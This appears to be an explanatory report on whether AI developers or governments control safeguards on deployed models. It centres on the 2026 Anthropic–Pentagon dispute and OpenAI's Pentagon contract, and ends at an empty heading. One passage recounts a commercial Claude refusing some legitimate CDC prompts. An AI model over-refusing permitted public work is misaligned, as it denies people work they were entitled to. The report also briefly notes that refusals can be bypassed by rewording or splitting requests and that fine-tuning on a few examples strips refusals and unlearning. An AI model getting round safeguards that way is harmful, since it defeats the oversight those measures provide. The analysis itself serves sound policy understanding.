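# Whether AI developers or governments should control the safeguards on deployed models

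## What deployment safeguards are and what it means to control them

A deployment safeguard is any measure that limits what an AI model will do once people are using it. The model may decline a request, a second program may block the answer, the company running the service may close the user's account, or a written policy may forbid the use. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build most of these measures. Governments buy the same models for their own work and also write the laws that developers operate under, so both have some claim to set the limits. The issue became prominent in early 2026, when Anthropic fell out with the US Department of Defense (now the Department of War, or "the Pentagon") over limits on the military's use of Claude. That dispute and others like it raise three questions: who should control the safeguards, how far the answer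 depends on trust in the particular government or agency, and what a written promise achieves compared with a limit built into the system.

### The layers of safeguard

The innermost layer is in the model itself. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. After a first round of training on text, developers train the model further on examples of declined requests, or reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. This produces trained refusals, a tendency to decline certain requests. Because this tendency is part of the weights, it goes wherever they go, and only someone who can train them can change it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that such training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. Users can get round refusals by rewording a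 request or breaking it into steps (a "jailbreak"), and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to remove them. Since refusals can fail, developers measure how often they hold. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that score its inputs or outputs and can flag or block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the answer as the model produces it. Their builders write rules defining harmful and permissible content, generate artificial examples from those rules and train the classifiers on the examples. If a new threat appears, they can revise the rules and retrain the classifiers without changing the model. A successor,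 *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds a classifier that evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation, and saves computing power by sending only flagged material to the more demanding check.

Classifiers miss some misuse, especially when someone splits a malicious task into harmless-looking pieces or spreads it over several accounts. Monitoring is meant to catch some of what they miss. Automated systems, and sometimes people, search stored traffic for patterns. The Frontier Model Forum notes that human reviewers are better at ambiguous cases, but they are slow and may have to read sensitive material. False alarms also occur, and OpenAI warns Astra's users that its checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

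Whoever runs the service has most of the power to change classifiers and monitoring. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models sold as an online service, examined 50 defences and found that customers could add 20 of them without the provider changing the service. The other 30, including safety classifiers of the kind just described, need the provider to act.

Account and access rules determine who may use a model and with which capabilities. A developer can verify identities, restrict a model to certain regions, or give vetted medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. These rules can keep out strangers but do much less to stop approved users from misusing their access. Customers can also set some of the rules. OpenAI gives organisations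 controls that restrict Astra to approved websites and applications, and Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a help page for businesses that build on Claude, suggests limiting end users to a fixed set of prompts and suspending repeat offenders.

The outermost layer is the usage policy, the written terms on what customers may not use the model for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who sends input to Claude, including customers who reach it through another company's cloud, and Anthropic reserves the right to warn, throttle, suspend or terminate users it suspects of a violation. A policy alone does not stop anyone who is willing to break it. It is also the easiest layer to change, because the developer can rewrite its standard terms, or agree different ones with a particular customer, without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the example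 that the company may allow carefully selected government bodies to analyse foreign intelligence. Under its own terms, Anthropic makes such an exception only if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. A use that a developer will not permit under any such arrangement is often called a red line.

### Four powers, and how they move

"Control" of a safeguard can mean the power to set it, to change it, to observe how people use the model, or to switch off the safeguard or the whole service. An organisation can easily have one of these powers without the others. For example, a company that can cut off a customer may be unable to see what the customer does, and so have no way of knowing when to act. Another company may see everything the customer does but have no power to intervene beyond complaining. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how one might govern models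 in use, similarly distinguishes mechanisms that monitor from mechanisms that enforce. It also treats the developer, who trains the model, and the deployer, who runs it for others, as separate roles, because they are often different organisations.

Suppose an analyst gives a model the names of two hundred people and asks it to work out, from their public posts, where each of them goes and whom they meet. None of them has agreed to this. Anthropic's ordinary terms prohibit the request because they ban tracking people's movements, online activities or associations without their consent. Who can intervene depends on where the model is running.

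| Where the model runs | Who sets the safeguards | Who can change them | Who can observe use | Who can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cloud | Developer; customer can add limits | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Third party's cloud | Developer, through training and conditions of access; cloud provider | Cloud provider for its own checks; developer through a new model or new terms | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
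| Closed government network | Developer before delivery; both sides by contract | Developer only through a replacement model or a new agreement | Government or its contractor | Government or its contractor |
| Downloaded weights | Developer before release | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

When the analyst uses the developer's own cloud, the request goes to servers the developer operates, so every layer of safeguards is available. The model may refuse the request, and a classifier may flag it if one exists for this kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to steer the model's response and, in a narrow set of cases, stopping the response entirely. The company also summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries together to find conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate.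 This matters here because a question about one person's public posts could be ordinary research, but the same question asked two hundred times is harder to explain. The analyst's employer can add its own limits but cannot loosen the developer's without permission.

When a model runs on a third party's cloud, another company sits between the developer and the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, through which customers use models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see the prompts, answers or logs. The model's trained refusals would still apply to the analyst's request, but AWS would do any monitoring after that. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own policies and the developer's,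 and may suspend a customer.

The developer keeps some influence here through the conditions it attaches to its model. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to its Claude Fable 5 models. AWS staff review the content, and AWS keeps it for up to 30 days and sends nothing to Anthropic. Customers have to opt in first, and Bedrock blocks requests to those models from customers that insist on zero retention, unless they have an exemption. An earlier version of the page provided for sharing customers' data with the developer where the developer required it. So a change in settings and terms moved the power to observe from one company to another without changing the model.

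The power to observe may move again. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a September 2026 announcement, describes a scheme in which the data needed to detect misuse stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers will be able to hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review, whether they buy directly or through a cloud partner, and that none of these options alters the model's behaviour. The technology news site The Stack points out that Anthropic still requires monitoring. The power to observe is then shared, because the customer keeps the records but the developer's systems must be able to check them.

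A closed government network is one that the developer cannot reach. The best-documented example involves Claude Gov, the versions of Claude made for US national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it in detail, relying on evidence that Anthropic supplied and the government did not rebut. Once the model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or view the prompts. A limited monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The model is static, so to change its behaviour Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving it. If the analyst works on this network and the model does not refuse, it will write the profiles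 without the developer knowing.

Better technology might partly restore a developer's ability to see how its model is used, but the prospects look poor when the other party is a capable state. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits on models in use, and found none adequate against a high-capability state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement (a second rater checked seven of the twenty), but the result is unsurprising because whoever runs the machines also decides what other software runs on them.

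An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer gives up nearly all control over its safeguards, because whoever runs a copy controls them. The model can still have trained refusals, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) these are much easier to remove than in a closed model, because a user can undo the safety training or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Developers are trying to build refusals that survive this. One family of methods, called "unlearning", aims to remove hazardous knowledge from the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers have broken state-of-the-art versions by fine-tuning a model (training it a little further) on as few as ten unrelated examples. The developer also can't recall a release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the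 2025 International AI Safety Report as saying that nobody can roll back all the existing copies. The analyst's employer may well add its own classifiers and logs, but the employer decides whether to do so.

### Contractual and technical control

Under contractual control, one party promises not to use the model in certain ways, and the other can enforce that promise afterwards by ending the agreement or going to court. Under technical control, the system is designed or operated to block the prohibited use, detect it or cut it off. The court called the usage policy on Claude Gov "a purely contractual limit", meaning that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Refusals trained into the model's weights would still operate in such a deployment, so a little technical control would remain, but the developer could not check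 whether the refusals were working or repair them if they weren't.

In practice the two kinds of control depend on each other. The human review on Bedrock is a technical safeguard that exists because a contract requires it. A contract can also remove limits. "All lawful uses" clauses vary in wording, but they let a government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the vendor's own policy forbids it. Under such a clause, the answer to the analyst's request would depend on whether the law allows an agency to build those profiles, rather than on the developer's rule against tracking people.

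### Government as customer, regulator and authority

A government can encounter these safeguards in three roles, and its powers differ in each. As a customer, it can negotiate, refuse the terms or buy elsewhere. The court treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor as undisputed. A government in this role has the same standing as any other large buyer, and a developer may also decline to sell to it.

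As a regulator, a government makes rules for a whole class of companies, whether or not it buys anything from them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and places extra duties on the developer. Ansari argues that such thresholds cover a model's training but not what happens when someone runs it. If he is right, rules for developers may do little to constrain an agency that runs its own copy on its own network.

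A government can also order a particular company to supply something, or to supply it on different terms, if a statute allows it. In the United States, that statute might be the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 the Pentagon warned Anthropic that it might use the act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. A developer can refuse a customer's demand and lose only the sale, but it cannot refuse a valid order in the same way, so it may be unable to keep its restrictions when a government customer invokes such a statute.

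## Anthropic and the Pentagon: contract limits the developer could not enforce

By early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on nearly all military uses of Claude but disagreed about lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's terms prohibited both, while the Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit. Anthropic could not technically prevent either use once it had delivered the model, so the dispute was over what the Pentagon would promise. The dispute still led the President to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

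The fullest account is the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which draws on Anthropic's evidence and on emails from the government's files.

### How Claude Gov was deployed

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and has no further role in deploying or running it.

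Claude Gov kept only some of the commercial model's safeguards. Training still shapes what the model will do, but Anthropic adjusted that training for the government. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case in Washington, explains that Claude Gov handles classified material that the standard versions may refuse. Of the safeguards that run while the model is in use, only the risk-scoring tool remained, and only the government or its contractors could act on a worrying pattern in its scores.

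The usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, the limits the court described as purely contractual.

The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version of the model before it goes into use, to protect against faults. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but neither runs nor supervises the tests. A deployed model does not change, so people use the same version that passed. Anthropic can influence the model through training before delivery, and it can decline to supply the next one.

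Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, disputed this account. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, he wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a later declaration, he listed ways the company could affect its models after delivery and mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that these engineers would have access only if the Pentagon granted it, and would work under the Pentagon's oversight. By the time both sides asked the court for judgment, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a running model.

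The government argued instead that AI models are opaque, so a future version might contain a hidden change that is hard to detect. This worry is more reasonable, because sample prompts reveal only the behaviour that those prompts bring out. But it applies to any vendor's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" systems. The government also offered no evidence that the existing tests were inadequate.

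None of this had troubled the Pentagon earlier. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance while both prohibitions were in force. The government's lawyers kept returning to one complaint from a government customer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the CDC to fix the problem. In that case, a developer's safeguards did interfere with legitimate public work, but the problem was a model refusing requests, whereas the Pentagon dispute was about contract terms.

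### From the contract to the ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn (in September, by Anthropic's account) the two sides began discussing a further deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From 4 December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two.

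On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every AI vendor. In a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He wrote that the department must use models free of usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. Defense One (2026) interpreted the clause to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

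Other parts of the memorandum also affect safeguards. Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning", so his demands covered how developers train models as well as the terms on which they sell them. He wanted vendors' newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and he told officials to remove "blockers" in testing and certification. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend). A department that relies on its own tests to catch defective models takes on more risk when it allows less time for testing.

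The dispute became public in January and February through press reports, a long essay by Amodei on AI risks and an interview he gave to the *New York Times*. On 24 February he met Hegseth in Washington. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February (5:01 in Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026)) to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of work with the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

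Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, and that Anthropic would help with the transition and keep its models available throughout.

President Trump posted his directive at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others already using it six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, but required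 Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic told customers that a formal designation would affect only their use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. In August the court held that both directives were unlawful retaliation.

Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation that evening. The two sides' drafts were evidently closer than their public statements implied, or at least Michael thought so.

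### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic later argued that a mistake could contribute to the deaths of American service members or civilians. In its complaint, the company also said it had never tested Claude for either of the disputed uses.

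Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those now used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracies. He thought fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human, might prove critical too, but argued that current models were not good enough for them and that the oversight they need did not yet exist. According to his statement, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept.

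A developer is well placed to make this argument because it knows how its model fails. But the customer can also test reliability, and the Pentagon already evaluates Claude for the tasks it has in mind. If trials showed that a later model worked safely in a particular weapon, the argument would be much weaker. It is therefore a better argument for a temporary restriction, with an agreed way to lift it, than for a permanent ban that only the developer can remove.

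Anthropic argued that surveillance law was out of date. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but Amodei pointed out that AI can automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. Legislators who wrote the existing rules did not have to consider this, because nobody could afford to have analysts do it for the whole population. An "all lawful uses" clause would therefore permit surveillance that, in his view, is lawful only because the law has not caught up with AI. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

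Anthropic had less special expertise here. It knows what its model makes possible, but whether the state should be allowed to do it is a political question, and a government could reasonably answer that Congress should settle it. Anthropic replied partly on principle, telling the court that giving up these limits would undermine its founding purpose.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth's main argument was that the government, rather than its suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces within the laws that Congress passes and the courts interpret. If a supplier forbids something the law allows, its executives have added a rule that no voter approved. In his directive, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and insisted on full access to its models for every lawful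 purpose. Trump made the same point when he complained that the company wanted the Pentagon to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. This argument would apply even if Anthropic's limits were wise.

Someone has to decide what a phrase like "mass surveillance" covers. The analyst in the previous section asks a model to profile two hundred people from their public posts. If those people are Americans, the request could be seen as mass surveillance or as an ordinary investigation with many suspects. Anthropic's terms would allow the company to claim a breach, while the Pentagon's preferred clause would leave government lawyers to decide whether the request was lawful, perhaps with a court reviewing their answer later. A military that buys from several vendors, each with its own prohibitions, would face such questions repeatedly, sometimes during an operation. In his memorandum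 Michael objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and in an email he asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use.

The Pentagon did not claim to need either use, which weakens its case. Lawfare (2026), a publication on national security law, reported on the day of the deadline that the Pentagon's spokesman agreed that both would be unlawful. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would not have limited the military's lawful use of Claude, and Amodei wrote that to his knowledge they had never slowed its adoption of the model. Most likely, the Pentagon cared about the precedent. Hegseth had just ordered the same clause for every AI contract, and an exception for one vendor would have encouraged others to ask for their own.

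The spokesman's assurance would not have satisfied Anthropic either, because Anthropic was worried about analysis of purchased data, which it believed was legal. Someone can sincerely promise never to conduct unlawful mass surveillance and still think it fine to run every commercially available record through a model. The two sides may therefore have meant different things by "mass surveillance", and agreeing on a definition would have done more to bring them together than another promise to obey the law.

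Anthropic and the Pentagon fought hard over terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Such terms still affect people who intend to comply. Government lawyers and contractors read them, and a supplier can sue over a breach or refuse to provide its next model. A refusal would matter to a department that wants new models within a month of release. Anthropic also had almost no other way to limit how the department used its models.

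### Did Anthropic want an "approval role"?

In his memorandum, Michael made the more specific accusation that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", meaning that commanders would need the company's consent during operations. This would be much more intrusive than a written prohibition agreed in advance. Three pieces of evidence are relevant to the claim.

Michael later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get approval for an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. The court treated this as an offer to relax the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on the decision chain. In its appeal brief, Anthropic denied ever saying that it wanted an approval role.

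Both descriptions contain some truth. Without the phone call, the two uses would have been prohibited outright, so the offer gave the Pentagon an additional option. But using that option would have meant asking a private company for permission, possibly during an operation, and the company could have refused. Anthropic would therefore have had an approval role within the two prohibited categories, though not over anything else the military did with Claude. An officer would understandably find that role intolerable, and the offer was probably a mistake on Anthropic's part, because it turned a general rule into a decision about a particular mission.

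Michael also said that during active military operations, an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the use of Claude in one of them while talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The government's record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, doubted that the operation was right, or had some other concern. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the directives of 27 February that Anthropic had no objection to it. A supplier's question at such a moment may well annoy a customer, but it is weak evidence that the supplier wanted to approve operations.

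However, according to its brief, Anthropic proposed contract language disclaiming any operational veto. This is a party's own account of its conduct, and the brief describes the proposed language without quoting it. The proposal is hard to reconcile with a demand for general authority over operations. It fits better with what Amodei had been telling the Pentagon by email, that his proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave and that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

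A disclaimer would not have removed the two prohibitions, though, and the Pentagon also called those a "veto." In that looser sense Anthropic did want a veto, because it wanted to forbid two kinds of use even if the law allowed them, but it had no way to exercise that veto on the battlefield.

### Could the Defense Production Act have removed the safeguards?

Whether the Korean War-era Defense Production Act could have given the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude depends on whether "unrestricted" means only removing contract terms or also retraining the model to remove its trained refusals. Accounts of Hegseth's threat differ on this point. According to the court, he spoke of compelling Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) quotes an Axios report that he wanted to force the company to "tailor its model to the military's needs", which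 suggests changes to the model itself.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) works through both possibilities. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later supported Anthropic in its appeal, but his analysis, published before the deadline, gives the government's arguments considerable weight. The power that agencies use most often lets the government require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. This power is well established but would not have helped, since the Pentagon already had Claude. Broader language in the same section allows the president to make a company accept a contract, and to allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. Governments have used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic,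 but courts have hardly tested it.

If the government had demanded only that Anthropic drop the contractual restrictions, it could have argued that the product was unchanged because the model would have the same weights and capabilities. The power to set conditions would then seem to cover the demand as a change in the terms of sale. Anthropic could have answered that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude without them to anyone. That answer would matter because the act's regulations generally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

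The facts of the negotiation help both sides. Anthropic told the appeals court that it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, which supports the claim that an unrestricted Claude would be a new product. But it had already rewritten that policy for the Pentagon and was willing to give up most of what remained. This makes the terms look separable from the model, which would help the government's case. Rozenshtein thinks neither side was certain to win, and that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

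Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been harder to justify, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that if Congress meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Some agencies have read the act more broadly, and the government could point out that its definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. But the Supreme Court has been sceptical of officials who find very large powers in ambiguous statutes, and it might have been here too.

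A similar question arose in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case a magistrate judge refused, ruling that Congress had chosen not to give the government this authority. The FBI relied on a general procedural law, so the Pentagon would have had a stronger case with a statute that expressly allows compulsion. But if a developer expresses its values when it trains a model, an order to remove those values might be compelled speech under the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether training counts as expression.

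An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that no government had used the act to force a company to make a product the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

How Claude Gov was deployed would have affected what each order achieved. Dropping the contract terms would have worked at once, because the Pentagon already had the model on its own systems and lacked only permission. Retraining would have required weeks or months of work by people who objected to it, followed by government tests to check the result. The Pentagon would also have been asking for a new model from a supplier it said it could not trust, even though it claimed to fear hidden changes in a future model.

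Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. A department can depend on a product and distrust the company that makes it, but if distrust is the problem, it would be strange to force that company to build the next version.

The threat could also have worked without an order, Rozenshtein noted, if Hegseth made it credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Rozenshtein also noted that a company facing criminal penalties would probably comply under protest while asking a court to intervene. Anthropic did not give way, and by 27 February, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the act in favour of the supply chain designation. That left unresolved whether the act covers a developer's safeguards. When Rozenshtein wrote, Congress had extended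 the act through September 2026, so using these powers after that would require another extension.

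## OpenAI and the Pentagon: all lawful purposes, with safeguards run by the developer

On 27 February 2026, hours after the administration cut off Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the wording Anthropic had refused, which let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". But OpenAI said it also kept control of the technical safeguards, which Anthropic did not have on Claude Gov.

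Most of what is known about the deal comes from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post of 28 February that the company updated on 2 March. The post quotes several clauses, but the full contract is not public. Poulson, who covers military contracts in a newsletter, explains that the Pentagon favours Other Transaction Agreements for AI work, and that these awards are exempt from disclosure on the government's spending website.

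OpenAI's work on the GenAI.mil platform is a different deployment. The company announced it on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work at the end of August, after months of security testing.

### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The first two are close to Anthropic's.

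To protect them, OpenAI offers the models only through the cloud and runs its safety stack around the models, with "full discretion" over what the stack contains. It can run and update classifiers. It says it will not supply models that lack safety training or put models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".

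Suppose the analyst from the first section asks an OpenAI model on this network to profile two hundred people. A classifier could flag or block the request, and if a reworded version got through, OpenAI could update the classifier. On Claude Gov, the only technical obstacle would be the model's own refusals. OpenAI made much the same comparison, writing that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's later findings about Claude Gov support that comparison, at least for Anthropic.

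OpenAI does not explain what "in the loop" means. The researchers might read prompts and be able to stop a use, or they might only give advice. It also matters who operates the cloud. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon had earlier used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI's policies did not apply, at a time when OpenAI forbade military use. Cloud deployment therefore provides protection only if OpenAI runs the safeguards. On a classified network, OpenAI can run them only if the Pentagon lets OpenAI's systems examine classified prompts and accepts OpenAI's updates.

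The Pentagon agreed to safeguards run by OpenAI just after telling Anthropic that no vendor could hold a veto. It may have agreed partly because it wanted safeguards too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the department "also wanted" technical safeguards to make the models behave as they should, according to NDTV Profit's *Pentagon Taps OpenAI After Kicking Off Anthropic From US Defence Systems* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, later called guardrails "negotiable" with each company but said they must fit the government's own values and restrictions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). A military has good reasons to want a model that doesn't malfunction, so many safeguards would suit both sides.

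A safeguard that blocks a lawful request is harder to reconcile with the deal. The Pentagon could cite "all lawful purposes" and OpenAI could cite its discretion over the safety stack, but none of the published clauses mentions the stack or settles which would prevail. This is probably the most important gap in the published text, because a classifier that stops a request during an operation would be a more effective veto than anything Anthropic had. Either the Pentagon gave OpenAI a power it had denied Anthropic, or it expects the stack to block only what the law already forbids. The second seems more likely, given Secretary Hegseth's January order against vendors' limits on lawful use.

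### Reading the clauses

The first published sentence permits any lawful use of the system, provided that the use also complies with the law, the military's "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The reference to law adds nothing, and the military decides its own operational requirements. The protocols might add a limit, but the published text does not identify them. If they include the safety stack, OpenAI's discretion would have a basis in the contract. But "well-established" would be an odd description of safeguards that Altman said his company was still going to build.

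The next sentence bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore prohibits only what another rule already forbids, and the Pentagon writes one of the three kinds of rule itself. OpenAI's red line has no such condition. It also omits the word "independently", which might exempt a model under light human supervision from the clause.

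The clause likewise covers high-stakes decisions only when the same authorities already require a human to approve them. It would therefore cover a social credit system only if an existing rule required a person to approve the system's decisions.

The contract then cites the 25 January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment. This restates existing policy, but it also implies that the Pentagon may deploy AI in such systems once they pass, since there would be little point in requiring tests for something the contract banned outright.

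For intelligence work, the Pentagon agrees to handle private information in line with legal authorities including the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act; and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence agencies. It must already obey all of these. It also agrees not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The word "unconstrained" makes this a weak limit, because almost any internal procedure is a constraint. The last clause bars using the system for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

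Contract clauses that require the Pentagon to obey existing law give OpenAI a possible remedy, but they add no new limit on the Pentagon. A supplier usually has no say when an agency breaks a surveillance statute, but if the contract repeats the statute, the supplier can treat the violation as a breach. OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract. The clauses do not address Anthropic's objection that the law is out of date.

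Altman's first statement described the arrangement fairly accurately. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles, that it "reflects them in law and policy", and that "we put them into our agreement". His principle for weapons was "human responsibility for the use of force". This is weaker than a ban on weapons that pick their own targets, because a commander can be responsible for such a weapon.

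### Whether the contract freezes today's law

OpenAI claims that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to current standards even if someone later loosens them. If this is right, restating the law in the contract does add a limit, which would begin to matter when the law changed.

The published wording supports the claim for Directive 3000.09, because the contract cites a dated version. It gives much less support for the other laws and directives. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" identify the statutes, which Congress has amended many times, rather than limit the contract to their original text. "Applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives" would ordinarily mean those in force at the time.

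If the Pentagon adopted a policy next year that let a certain weapon fire without human control, the contract would still hold it to the 2023 testing requirement. But the ban on directing autonomous weapons would no longer cover that weapon unless a law or regulation required human control of it, because Pentagon policy no longer would. OpenAI could argue that citing the 2023 directive fixes the meaning of the whole clause, and an unpublished clause may make that explicit. Based on the published text, OpenAI's claim is sound for testing but doubtful for human control, which matters most to the red line.

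### The amendment of 2 March

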